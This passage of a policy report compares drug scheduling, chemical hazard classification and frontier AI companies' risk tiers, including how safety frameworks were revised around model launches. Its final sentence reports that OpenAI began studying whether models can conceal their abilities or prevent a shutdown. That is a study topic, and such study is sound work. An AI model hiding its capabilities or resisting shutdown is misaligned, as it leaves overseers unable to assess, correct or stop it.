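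In an emergency, the DEA can temporarily place a substance in Schedule I if it finds an "imminent hazard to the public safety". It has to consider only the pattern of abuse, its extent and the risk to public health. It must publish its grounds 30 days ahead and consider any comments from the health department, but it does not have to wait for an evaluation. The Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances*, which discusses temporary scheduling of a compound from the kratom tree, notes that these orders are not subject to judicial review. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Touby v. United States* (1991) that a defendant prosecuted under such an order can challenge it.

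Even this shortened procedure gives people more protection than Anthropic got in June. The DEA has to publish its reasons and wait a month before issuing the order, and the order expires.

The 1986 analogue rule targets chemists who slightly alter a banned molecule to escape the law. It treats an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if the substance is an analogue of a controlled drug and is intended for human consumption. Broadly, an analogue must have a structure substantially similar to that of a Schedule I or II drug, and either have a similar effect or come from someone who claims or intends that it will. To decide whether a seller meant people to consume the substance, a court can consider its marketing and whether its price makes sense for its supposed use. A "not for human consumption" label is not enough on its own to prove that the seller didn't intend people to consume it.

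The government can therefore act against a substance on the day it appears. But the substance's legal status is uncertain, because the first body to classify it may be a jury trying someone for selling it. Expert witnesses can disagree about whether two molecules are "substantially similar", and a verdict in one case does not add the chemical to a list that applies to everyone else.

### Fentanyl and 24 million chemicals

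In February 2018, the DEA temporarily scheduled the chemical relatives of fentanyl as a class. Bureaucracy Times' *The Two Year Emergency Order That Needed Seven Years* (2026) draws on the same GAO review to describe what happened next.

The DEA waited until April 2019 to ask the health department for evaluations, and the first ones arrived in July 2020, after the order's original two years had run out. FDA officials told the auditors that the class could contain close to 24 million chemicals, depending on which changes to the molecule are included. At a hundred evaluations a day, evaluating them all would take more than 650 years. Congress extended the order repeatedly, and the HALT Fentanyl Act permanently placed the whole class in Schedule I in July 2025.

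Class-wide control stops chemists from evading the law with new variants, which evaluating substances one at a time could never have done. But the class includes chemicals that nobody has tested, and some may be harmless or even useful. Research organisations warned the GAO in 2021 that courts could convict people over substances with little or no potential for abuse. The new law sets a minimum sentence of ten years for trafficking 100 grams or more, so someone could spend a decade in prison over a substance that should not have been controlled. Congress did make research on these substances easier, for example by letting one registration cover several sites.

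The expiry date was meant to force a proper evaluation, but no evaluation of that size was possible, so Congress had to keep voting for extensions. Those votes at least made elected politicians take responsibility for the emergency.

### Hydrocodone moves up after 15 years

Congress's original schedules classified hydrocodone, an opioid painkiller, according to what it was mixed with. The pure drug went into Schedule II, but tablets that combined up to 15 milligrams of it with a useful amount of another medicine went into Schedule III. The European Commission, by contrast, generally doesn't let added safeguards move an AI model out of the high tier.

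The combination tablets became some of the most widely prescribed medicines in the country, and people abused them on a large scale. The attempt to move them took this course:

- **1999:** a doctor petitioned the DEA to move the tablets to Schedule II.
- **2004:** the DEA asked the health department for an evaluation.
- **2008:** the department recommended leaving them in Schedule III.
- **2009:** the DEA sent more data and asked again.
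- **2012:** Congress ordered the FDA to hold a public meeting on the question.
- **January 2013:** the FDA's outside advisers voted 19 to 10 for Schedule II.
- **December 2013:** the health department changed its recommendation to Schedule II.
- **2014:** the DEA proposed the move in February, issued the final rule on 22 August and put it into effect on 6 October.

Once the DEA and the health department agreed, the rule took less than ten months. Nearly all the delay came earlier, while the DEA waited to ask, the department studied the question and the two disagreed. The division of powers let the health department check the DEA, which in this case probably kept a dangerous product in too low a schedule for years.

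After the move, patients needed a new prescription each time, because doctors can't authorise refills for Schedule II drugs. Jones, Lurie and Throckmorton (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2016) found that prescriptions for the tablets fell by about 22% in the following year, mostly because refills disappeared. Prescriptions for other opioid painkillers rose by about 5%, which suggests that some patients switched. The study measured prescribing, so it doesn't show how many overdoses the new schedule prevented or how many people in pain went without treatment.

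### Marijuana, 1972 to 2026

Congress put marijuana in Schedule I in 1970. Two years later the National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML) petitioned to move it. The government at first refused to consider the petition, and courts sent it back several times. In 1988, after long hearings, the DEA's own administrative law judge, Francis Young, recommended moving marijuana to Schedule II. The head of the DEA rejected the recommendation the next year, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 1994, 22 years after the petition.

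By then the DEA had a five-part test for accepted medical use, which required, among other things, adequate, well-controlled studies showing that the drug worked. Marijuana had few such studies, partly because Schedule I, the strictest category, makes research difficult. A drug could therefore stay in Schedule I for lack of evidence, even though being in Schedule I had helped prevent researchers from gathering it. The DEA applied the test again in 2016, when it rejected two more petitions, and the health department supported the rejections.

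President Biden asked for a new review of marijuana in October 2022, and in August 2023 the health department recommended Schedule III, after replacing the five-part test used in 2016 with a two-part one. The new test asks whether licensed practitioners already have widespread experience with medical use of the drug under state programmes, and whether credible science supports at least one of those uses. Bureaucracy Times' *A Public Hearing Got Stayed for a Year While Nobody Could Agree* (2026) describes how the Justice Department then overruled the DEA's reading of the law. Attorney General Merrick Garland proposed moving marijuana to Schedule III in May 2024, but the hearing stalled.

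President Trump revived the plan with an executive order on 18 December 2025. On 23 April 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced that the acting Attorney General, Todd Blanche, was immediately moving FDA-approved marijuana products and those covered by a state medical licence to Schedule III, and ordering a new hearing on the rest.

For the immediate step, Blanche used the treaty route, which lets the Attorney General choose the schedule "he deems most appropriate" to meet the country's international obligations, without the usual findings or procedures. This spared medical marijuana a process that had gone on for decades, but Blanche also did not have to hear from anyone first. Reason's headline, *Medical marijuana rescheduling is legally puzzling but a 'huge win'* (2026), reflects the mixed reaction.

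The hearing on the rest began on 29 June. DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* page offers transcripts of all 11 days, a degree of openness that the NSA's framework for AI models lacks. But according to Hasse, every outside party the DEA admitted opposed the change, and NORML complains in *Judge Temporarily Stays Marijuana Rescheduling Proceedings* (2026) that the DEA shut out NORML and other reform groups. Law360's *Marijuana Rescheduling Critics Assail Government's Standard* reports that a DEA lawyer told the judge that even the opponents could not use the hearing to attack the new test for medical use, so the hearing did not cover the most consequential choice in the case.

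After the GAO published its review, three opponents won a pause on 29 September. Judge Derek Julius later refused to reopen the hearing for testimony on the review but allowed more written arguments, according to NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026). Angell's *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026) reported that both sides had filed their final briefs by 6 November. The judge is not known to have made a recommendation by early December, and the DEA would still have to issue a final rule after receiving one.

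In December 2026, 54 years after the first petition, marijuana is in two schedules. Approved and state-licensed medical products are in Schedule III, and all other marijuana is in Schedule I. The DEA began approving more than 900 medical dispensaries at the end of October (Zimmermann, 2026, *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries*). Cannabis companies have sued over the new rules, and the DEA is contesting the suits (Angell, 2026, *DEA pushes back on cannabis biz lawsuits over rescheduling rules*). Jackson (2026) argues in *DEA's Medical Cannabis Rules Are Working As Intended* that the rules make sense for a pharmaceutical drug but that cannabis isn't one.

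Jackson's complaint points to a problem that measuring risk better would not fix. Each schedule imposes a full set of duties, which may suit some of its drugs badly. Other laws also attach consequences to a drug's schedule. Federal tax law, for instance, stops businesses that sell Schedule I or II drugs from deducting most of their ordinary expenses, so a scheduling decision about medical evidence can also determine whether a business owes much more tax.

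### Where ministers and states have the last word

In Britain, the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 sorts drugs into Classes A, B and C, with the heaviest penalties for Class A. The Home Secretary must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a panel of experts, before asking Parliament to approve a change, but does not have to follow the council's advice, even on questions of science.

Ministers have overruled the council several times. The government moved cannabis from Class B to Class C in 2004, then moved it back in 2009 against the council's advice. It also rejected the council's 2009 recommendation to move ecstasy down from Class A. Later that year the Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed the council's chair, David Nutt, who had publicly criticised these decisions. In 2023 ministers put nitrous oxide in Class C although the council had advised against it.

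An elected minister can legitimately weigh things that pharmacologists don't measure, such as the message a penalty sends. The advantage of the British system is that the council publishes its advice, so everyone can see when this happens. An American official who wants a different outcome has a reason to dispute the science instead, because the health department's power lies in the science. But if a minister can dismiss an adviser for disagreeing in public, the next adviser has a reason to keep quiet.

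Under the international drug treaties, the World Health Organization's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence reviews substances, and the 53 states on the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs vote on how to schedule them. In December 2020 the commission voted 27 to 25 to accept the organisation's advice to remove cannabis from the strictest schedule of the 1961 treaty. The 1971 treaty on psychotropic substances makes the organisation's assessments decisive on medical and scientific matters but also lets states consider social, economic and legal factors.

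American officials invite the public into this process. In a February notice, *International Drug Scheduling* (2026), the FDA asked for comments on recommendations covering coca leaf, two synthetic opioids and a synthetic cannabinoid. American law requires the country's delegate to follow the health department's recommendation in votes under the 1971 treaty. The scientists therefore have more control over that vote than over the choice of schedule at home.

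### Do the categories track harm?

After his dismissal, Nutt founded an independent committee of drug scientists. In *Drug harms in the UK*, published in the *Lancet*, Nutt, King and Phillips (2010) reported its attempt to measure the harm of 20 drugs. At a one-day workshop, the experts scored each drug from 0 to 100 on 16 criteria, nine for harm to users (such as death and dependence) and seven for harm to others (such as crime and damage to families). They then agreed on how much each criterion should matter:

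overall score = (weight 1 × score 1) + … + (weight 16 × score 16), where the weights add up to 1

Alcohol was rated the most harmful with 72 points, ahead of heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. Tobacco scored 26, cannabis 20, ecstasy 9 and LSD 7. Britain puts ecstasy and LSD in Class A with heroin, while alcohol and tobacco are in no class. The scores had almost no correlation with the British classes (0.04).

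Such a score depends heavily on the weights given to its criteria. Suppose there are only two criteria, and one drug scores 100 for deaths and 0 for crime while another scores 20 and 80. With a weight of 0.7 on deaths and 0.3 on crime, the first drug leads by 70 to 38. If the weights are swapped, the second leads by 62 to 30. No experiment can establish which weights are right. Nutt and colleagues found that their ranking stayed stable under moderate changes to the weights, and a later panel of experts from across the European Union produced a similar order. But people with similar training may also share values, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the ranking than it seems.

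Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in the journal *Addiction*, objected to basing schedules on such a ranking because harm depends on how many people use a drug, how they take it and what the law already does about it, which a single number doesn't show. Alcohol's score, for example, partly reflects its legal sale to tens of millions of Britons. Legislators need to know how much harm a change of category would prevent or cause, and a ranking of present harm doesn't show this. Rolles and Measham (2011) added that the scores mix the effects of the drugs with those of prohibition, such as contaminated supplies.

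These objections weaken the claim that heroin is exactly eight times as harmful as LSD, but they don't justify the British classes. A scheme that sets prison sentences by harm should bear some relation to even a rough and debatable measure of harm. American schedules are harder to test this way because they also depend on medical use, but they too leave out alcohol and tobacco, which Congress exempted in the Act.

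### What AI classifiers could borrow

The Act gives its scientists a narrow power that an AI law could copy. A technical body's findings about what a model can do would bind the official who assigns the label, but that official or the legislature would still decide how much risk to accept. Executive Order 14409 doesn't divide the decision this way, since the NSA director must consult other officials but doesn't have to accept anyone's findings.

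The marijuana case shows where this division of work could fail. Whether a drug has an "accepted medical use" is partly a scientific question and partly a legal one, and whichever agency defined the term largely determined the answer. Whether a model gives a novice "meaningful help" in making a weapon is the same kind of question. A law that splits the work would also have to name who interprets such terms, and it should allow challenges to the definitions.

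Emergency powers that expire would also suit AI models, but they should expire sooner than they do for drugs. Two years is far too long when Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in five months. The fentanyl order shows that the permanent review must also be small enough to finish before the emergency order expires.

Under the analogue rule, a court can start by comparing chemical structures, because molecules with similar structures often have similar effects. A version for AI might cover distilled models that stay below a compute threshold, but it would have to depend almost entirely on tests of what the models do, because nobody can tell from two models' weights whether they are equally good at cyberattack.

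The deeper difference is that a molecule is fixed, while a model's abilities can grow after it is evaluated. Fentanyl has the same effect on the body whichever laboratory tests it, and an evaluation from 2010 still describes the substance accurately, even though how people use it and what doctors know can change. A model can become more capable when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to better tools, so a finding about a model needs a date and a description of the version and tools the testers used.

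Drug officials can also wait for evidence of abuse, which AI officials may not be able to do. Two of the eight factors concern abuse that has already happened, and the DEA drew on years of such data for its second request on hydrocodone. A tier meant to prevent a model from helping someone cause mass casualties has to work before there is any record of abuse.

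## How does chemical hazard classification divide the work between producers and authorities?

Governments leave most chemical classification to the companies that make or import the substances, because there are far more than any agency could examine at the DEA's pace of 208 in six years. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA, 2013) counted about 110,000 substances in its public inventory of suppliers' classifications. Governments jointly write the classification criteria, and in the EU they also decide the classification for the most serious hazards.

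### Common criteria for all producers

The criteria come from the United Nations' Globally Harmonized System, or GHS. Before it existed, countries set their own criteria, so the same solvent could need a poison label in one country and not in another. The foreword to the UN's *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals* (2024) describes more than a decade of work by toxicologists, fire experts and many others, which required a "willingness to compromise". They could draw on the largely common rules that the transport industry already had for physical hazards and acute poisoning. The UN revises the system every two years, and PubChem's *GHS Classification (Rev.11, 2025) Summary* covers the eleventh edition.

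The GHS binds companies only where a country writes it into law. It is not a treaty, and each country can choose which parts to adopt.

The system sorts dangers into hazard classes, such as flammability, cancer or harm to aquatic life, and divides most classes into categories. The category depends on a measured quantity in some classes and on the strength of the evidence in others. For cancer, category 1A covers substances known to cause it in people, 1B covers those presumed to do so, mostly from animal studies, and category 2 covers those suspected of it. Because these categories are based on how certain scientists are that a substance causes cancer, a category 2 carcinogen may be more potent than one in category 1A.

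### Classifying caffeine

Acute toxicity, the harm from a single or short exposure, is among the easiest classes to apply. The usual measure is the LD50, the dose that kills half of a group of test animals, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. FAO's *Assigning hazard categories*, a guide from the UN's food and agriculture agency, summarises the criteria. For a substance that somebody swallows, they are:

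| Category | LD50 (mg per kg) | Warning on the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 | Fatal if swallowed |
| 2 | Over 5, up to 50 | Fatal if swallowed |
| 3 | Over 50, up to 300 | Toxic if swallowed |
| 4 | Over 300, up to 2,000 | Harmful if swallowed |
| 5 | Over 2,000, up to 5,000 | May be harmful if swallowed |

The EU has not adopted category 5, as a comparison by ECHA (2025) shows.

*The acute lethal dose 50 (LD50) of caffeine in albino rats* (Adamson, 2016) reports an LD50 of 367. That puts caffeine in category 4, and anyone who checks the figure against the table will get the same result. But many safety data sheets quote an older figure of 192, which would put it in category 3. Two careful suppliers could therefore print different warnings on caffeine because they relied on different studies.

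A formula extends the method to mixtures:

100 ÷ LD50 of the mixture = sum of (percentage of each toxic ingredient ÷ its own LD50)

If a powder is 20% caffeine and the rest is harmless, its estimated LD50 is 100 ÷ (20 ÷ 367) = 1,835, so it stays in category 4. At 10% caffeine the estimate is 3,670, which is outside the EU's categories. The supplier can calculate this without testing on more rats. Nobody has a similar formula for predicting what an AI model can do once a customer connects it to particular tools.

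These calculations measure hazard, which is the harm a substance can do, and leave out how much caffeine anyone is likely to swallow. Risk is the chance that the substance will do that harm, so it also depends on exposure. A sealed drum of caffeine and a heaped spoonful in somebody's drink have the same hazard but very different risks. Because classification depends only on hazard, a manufacturer can classify a substance without knowing what each customer will do with it. Other laws then base rules on the category, such as who must wear gloves or what shops may not sell to the public.

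OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological thresholds mostly describe what a model can help someone do, which is close to hazard, while Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm, which is closer to risk.

### Suppliers classify first

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008* (2008), usually called the Classification, Labelling and Packaging Regulation, makes a version of the UN criteria binding. Manufacturers, importers and companies that process chemicals must collect the available information on a substance, judge whether it is reliable and compare it with the criteria. When the criteria cannot be applied directly to the data, they must weigh all the evidence using expert judgement. Manufacturers and importers then have one month from the first sale to notify ECHA of the result, which goes into the inventory.

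The regulation generally doesn't require suppliers to run new tests for health hazards. A separate law, REACH, fills much of that gap by requiring companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance a year to register it with safety data. They must supply more data at larger volumes. If suppliers only had to classify honestly, those who had never looked for hazards would have an advantage.

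### When the EU decides

The EU normally sets a harmonised classification for certain hazards, which suppliers must use in place of their own. These hazards are cancer, genetic damage, reproductive harm and respiratory allergies, along with all the hazards of active ingredients in pesticides and biocides. *Regulation (EU) 2024/2865* (2024), which revised the system, added hormone disruption and several kinds of pollutant that persist in the environment. Most of these hazards cause harm only after a delay. A worker who burns a hand can complain to the supplier that day, but one who develops a tumour 20 years later may never learn which product caused it, so the supplier has little commercial reason to correct a mistaken classification.

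| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Announce a coming proposal | National authority or supplier | ECHA publishes the notice within a week |
| Take public comments | ECHA | Usually 60 days |
| Give a scientific opinion | ECHA's Risk Assessment Committee | 18 months from receiving the proposal |
| Adopt a binding entry in Annex VI | European Commission | Preferably by the end of the year after the opinion |
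| Object | European Parliament or Council | Two months, which either can extend by two |
| Change labels | Suppliers | Usually 18 months after the entry becomes law |

The committee's 18-month limit appears in ReachOnline's *Article 37*, which reproduces the older text, and the 2024 revision did not change the limit. If everyone used all the time allowed, the process would take about five years.

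National governments nominate the scientists who sit on the committee. The scientists assess the evidence themselves and may choose a stricter or more lenient category than the proposer wanted. *UPL Europe and Indofil Industries Netherlands v Commission* (2025) describes one such case, involving the fungicide mancozeb. Mancozeb was in category 2 for harm to reproduction, and the country leading the review proposed no classification for that hazard. In November 2018 the committee concluded that it belonged in category 1B, one step stricter than before.

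The Commission can depart from the opinion, whereas American health officials' scientific findings bind the DEA. But it would need scientific reasons of similar weight to do so, and in practice it usually follows the opinion. Once the entry is in Annex VI, suppliers may not substitute their own view of that hazard. They still classify every hazard the entry leaves out, so one label can combine an official cancer warning with the supplier's own assessment of skin irritation.

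Suppliers can also start the process, but only for a hazard that has no entry yet. A company with new evidence against an existing entry must persuade a national authority to take up its case.

Until 2024, the EU depended largely on national authorities to volunteer classification proposals, and many lacked the staff. The revision lets the Commission ask ECHA or the European Food Safety Authority to prepare one. Officials are also to propose classifying similar substances as a group where the science allows, but they must show that data on some members reliably predict the properties of the rest. The DEA did not have to show this when it controlled the chemical relatives of fentanyl as a class.

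### How often suppliers disagree

By the first deadline in January 2011, companies had sent ECHA about 3.1 million notifications for some 107,000 substances, an average of roughly 29 each. The resulting public inventory shows how much companies differ when they classify substances themselves. According to DGUV's *Classification and Labelling Inventory (C&L)*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, most substances have numerous different classifications in the inventory, and ECHA does not verify the entries.

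Many of these differences may be legitimate. One supplier's product may contain a toxic impurity that another's lacks, or one supplier may sell a fine powder and another solid blocks. Other differences come from missing data, outdated entries, or mistakes. The DGUV guide warns that users normally cannot tell from the inventory which explanation applies.

Suppliers would sometimes disagree even if all of them were careful, because test results vary. Karmaus and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Variability Across Rat Acute Oral Systemic Toxicity Studies*, collected repeated LD50 studies for up to 2,441 chemicals. Two studies of the same chemical gave the same hazard category only about 60% of the time. Two careful suppliers who each ran their own test would therefore disagree about 40% of the time. In practice, many suppliers share data, which makes their labels agree more often but doesn't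 make the shared study more accurate.

Inspectors also found errors when they checked 3,391 mixtures on the EU market, producing a widely quoted figure of 44% for faulty classification and labelling. *Is industry really classifying and labelling hazardous mixtures incorrectly*, an industry commentary, disputes the figure, partly because the inspectors' questionnaire was unclear about whether listing extra hazards counted as a fault, and because the sample may not represent the millions of mixtures on sale. The figure is weak evidence for the exact rate of error, but the sample would have to be very unrepresentative for almost every label on the market to be right.

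Suppliers sometimes choose the stricter label. In *The impact of REACH on classification for human health hazards* (2014), Oltmanns, Bunke and colleagues compared companies' registration files with the official entries for 142 chemicals used in very large amounts in the EU. Companies had classified 37 of them more strictly than the law required, and for 29 of those they had added at least one kind of health hazard missing from the official entry. About a third of the added hazards were based on tests that companies had run to meet the registration rules, and the rest on a reassessment of older studies. These were well-studied chemicals from large producers, so the result may not hold for a small importer's pigment. But it suggests that official lists go out of date too, and that a duty to produce data can make self-classification stricter.

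European law has long required suppliers to make every effort to agree on a classification, according to the Irish regulator HSA's page *C&L Inventory*. This had limited effect because a company lost nothing by disagreeing. Since 1 July 2026, a date confirmed in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2439* (2025), a supplier has had to give reasons if it notifies a classification milder than the most severe one in the inventory, or if it introduces a more severe one. ECHA must ask for a correction when it considers an entry incomplete, wrong or obsolete. It must also publish the name of whoever submitted an entry, unless the company justifies keeping it confidential.

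A comment in a Council of the EU document pointed out a practical difficulty with the first of these duties. The inventory holds classifications without the studies behind them, so a supplier can defend its own label but generally cannot work out why a competitor chose a different one. Publishing the companies' names helps a little, because they can then contact each other.

The revision also gave suppliers six months to change a label after deciding that a product is more dangerous than they had thought. The EU postponed that rule to 2028 before it took effect. In November 2026, ministers approved a further delay to 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026). *Chemikalien-Omnibus* (Dobler, 2026) reports that the limit will be 15 months instead of six. A company could then legally keep a label for more than a year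 after learning that it understated a hazard.

### The American workplace rule

The United States leaves classification to suppliers, even for cancer hazards. The Hazard Communication Standard, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) brought into line with the GHS in 2012, requires manufacturers and importers to classify the chemicals they supply to workplaces. They must consider all the available scientific evidence but don't have to run tests. They put the classification on the label and on a safety data sheet, and employers may rely on it.

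OSHA does not approve these classifications, keeps no public inventory of them and has no equivalent of Annex VI. Its closest rule requires manufacturers to disclose on the data sheet whether the US National Toxicology Program, the International Agency for Research on Cancer or OSHA itself has identified the chemical as a carcinogen. Manufacturers must disclose such a finding even if they disagree with it.

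OSHA can inspect a company and penalise it for a wrong label. California relies on the same kind of check for frontier AI developers. This works only if somebody notices the error, and without an inventory, an inspector in one factory can't easily see that 20 other suppliers gave the same chemical a stricter label.

### Nine years of titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide is the white pigment in many paints, plastics and cosmetics. In May 2016, ANSES, the French agency for food, environmental and occupational safety, proposed that the EU classify it as a category 1B carcinogen when inhaled. The General Court's *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022) records that interested parties then commented and that the Risk Assessment Committee agreed by consensus in September 2017 on the milder category 2. The Commission held its own consultation in early 2019 and published a binding classification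 in February 2020.

The entry covered only powder in which at least 1% of the particles measured 10 micrometres or less, small enough to breathe in. It included an unusual note that the danger arises when someone inhales so much dust that the lungs can no longer clear it properly.

Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment sued, supported by European and American trade associations. Several national governments and ECHA supported the Commission. In November 2022 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled the classification.

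Its main reason concerned a single number. The committee had relied heavily on a study by Heinrich and colleagues, in which rats that breathed the dust developed lung tumours. Large amounts of many otherwise fairly harmless dusts can do this, so the committee had to check that the rats' lungs had not been excessively overloaded. That depended on how much space the dust took up:

volume = mass ÷ density

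The committee used the density of separate particles. But titanium dioxide particles clump together, and the gaps between them make a clump less dense than the particles in it, according to the National Law Review's account of the ruling. For example, 4 milligrams of dust fill 1 cubic millimetre at a density of 4 grams per cubic centimetre, and 2 cubic millimetres at half that density. The committee may therefore have underestimated the overload and accepted a study it should have treated more cautiously.

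The General Court added a second reason. The law classifies substances that have an "intrinsic property" to cause cancer, and the judges thought that tumours caused by the sheer quantity of dust did not show such a property.

France and the Commission appealed to the Court of Justice. In February 2025 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advises that court, sided with them. Ćapeta argued that the General Court had simply disagreed with the experts' assessment, and that a hazard that comes from a substance's physical form can count as intrinsic. The judges followed only part of this advice. *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) reports that on 1 August 2025 they found the General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself whether the density figure was appropriate, which was a scientific question. They still upheld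 the annulment, because the committee had not considered all the relevant factors when it assessed the study. They did not rule on the meaning of "intrinsic property".

EU judges may thus ask whether the experts considered clumping, but may not choose the right density themselves. This distinction is not sharp, since a judge who calls clumping relevant has already made a modest scientific judgement. The experts still have considerable discretion. The classification might well have survived if the committee had discussed the clumps and explained why the study remained usable.

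The courts removed the official label without finding that the dust is safe. Suppliers must therefore now decide for themselves whether to warn of a cancer hazard, and an authority could make a new proposal with better reasoning. The label had applied from October 2021 until the final judgment, because an EU regulation normally stays in force until the higher court has dealt with an appeal.

foodwatch's *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, from a consumer campaign group, warns that the ruling may embolden companies to attack other classifications, and complains that industry had kept back data on the smallest particles. The law firm ALTIUS, in *Titanium dioxide*, welcomes it as proof that regulators' discretion is "far from absolute". The campaigners have a point, because a company with a large legal budget can comb a long opinion for one missing factor. But this factor affected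 whether the most important study could support the conclusion at all, and a review that could not catch such an omission would not be worth much.

The same courts would hear a challenge to the Commission's designation of an AI model. Suppose a developer objected that its model had seen a benchmark's answers during training. If the Commission's decision never mentioned the problem, the designation could be annulled. But if the Commission had examined the leak and explained why the other evidence was enough, the judges should defer to that assessment. An official who classifies AI models in the EU should therefore record every serious objection and the answer to it, which would also let outsiders check the reasoning.

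### What could transfer to AI

The most useful idea for AI is that the people who set the criteria need not be the ones who apply them. Governments could agree on one wording for the biological thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now each write for themselves, and still let the companies make the first classification. The UN's experts began where existing rules were already similar. For AI, the equivalent starting point would probably be the threshold for help with known biological weapons, because the three companies already describe similar dangers there.

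Developers could also adopt categories for strength of evidence. Anthropic put Opus 5.5 in its CB-1 tier because it could not rule out the ability, whereas OpenAI put Astra in Critical after finding that the model had met the threshold. A chemist would call the first case "suspected" and the second "known". With these categories on the label, a company could apply safeguards early without appearing to admit more than it had found, and the public could see how much was still in doubt.

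A public register would work less well for AI models than for chemicals. ECHA's inventory exposes disagreement because dozens of companies classify the same substance. Only OpenAI classifies Astra, so a register of developers' labels would have one entry per model, with nothing to compare it to. It would also need assessments from outside groups such as METR and SecureBio, or from a government laboratory. A developer could then have to explain publicly why its label was milder than the strictest outside assessment, much as chemical suppliers now must. Models with downloadable weights are closer to chemicals, because many companies offer the same model and each could file its own assessment.

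The EU's division by severity of harm would suit AI too. A public authority could make binding decisions on a few abilities, such as help with mass-casualty weapons, and leave the rest to developers. As with chemicals, the harm may appear too late, or be too large, for customers' complaints to correct the developer. The EU's timetable would be too slow for AI, because a committee with 18 months to give an opinion would still be studying one model when several successors had come out. The authority could save some time by classifying related models as a group, if it could show that tests of one predict the abilities of the others.

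AI most lacks a set of agreed tests with known error. The LD50 is a crude measure, and rats are an imperfect guide to people, but thousands of repeated studies allowed Karmaus and colleagues to estimate the measure's uncertainty at 0.24 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.74 in either direction. Caffeine's measured LD50 of 367 could therefore plausibly be anything from about 210 to 640, a range that includes the boundary between categories 3 and 4 at 300. To be fairly sure that a substance belonged in category 4, a cautious regulator could ask for a measured LD50 of at least 300 × 1.74, or about 520.

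That margin is a safety buffer of the kind Caputo and colleagues recommend for AI models. A regulator can calculate how wide the buffer should be for a chemical. Before anyone could do the same for a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, several independent teams would have to test the same version of the model, with the same tools and a fixed amount of effort, and publish how much their results differed. Until then, a developer or agency that sets a buffer can only guess at its size.

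## How does a model move between tiers, and how do the tiers themselves change?

A model can change tiers because it is retested or because the boundary between tiers moves, and moving the boundary can undo the effect of a retest. Suppose a company's high tier starts at 60 points on a cyberattack test. A retest raises a model's score from 55 to 65, so the model enters the high tier. If the company then raises the threshold to 70, the model drops out again, although nobody has learned anything new about it. The company could also keep the threshold at 60 and weaken the duties attached to the tier, which would leave the model in the high tier but give people less protection.

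### What the three companies have changed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all rewritten their safety frameworks since the start of 2025. Anthropic is the easiest to follow, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a log of changes since 2023. These are the main revisions from March 2025 onwards:

| Date | Version | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
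| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; research threshold split in two; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Low and Medium levels removed; persuasion moved out of the framework; new research categories added | Mixed |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
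| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Harmful manipulation added | Tighter |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Pledge to hold back unsafe models replaced; risk reports added | Looser duties, more disclosure |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Lower "tracked" levels and stronger security added; rule for reassessing new versions narrowed | Mostly tighter |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Higher weapons threshold (CB-2) rewritten | Disputable |
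| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Research threshold excludes AI gains that only offset a slowdown | Narrower |

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy changed the duties most. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic now promises only what it can do regardless of what its competitors do. It argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it concedes that this has not yet happened. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about such constraints than to retain promises a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

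Two of Anthropic's edits came shortly before launches they affected. Version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that the ASL-3 security standard has to stop. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. The company argued that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get it through a jailbreak than by stealing the model.

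Anthropic made the second edit, to the CB-2 threshold, on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Mythos 5. In March 2025, the corresponding threshold covered models that could "substantially uplift" moderately resourced state programmes, whereas the current one covers models that can substitute for scarce experts. Anthropic believed that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet placed it below CB-2. That placement would have been harder to justify under a threshold based on help. But the two versions also describe different attackers, and Anthropic had rewritten the whole policy in February, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the May edit. Anthropic said the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern".

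Timing alone is weak evidence that a company moved a threshold to suit a model. In autumn 2026, Anthropic launched new models about every two weeks, so almost any change to a threshold would have come shortly before a launch. A company could remove most of the suspicion by classifying its next model under both the old and new wording and publishing both results.

OpenAI published its current framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released its o3 model. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but would now release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the earlier version rated models after taking safeguards into account. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI also began to study whether models can conceal their abilities or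 prevent a shutdown.

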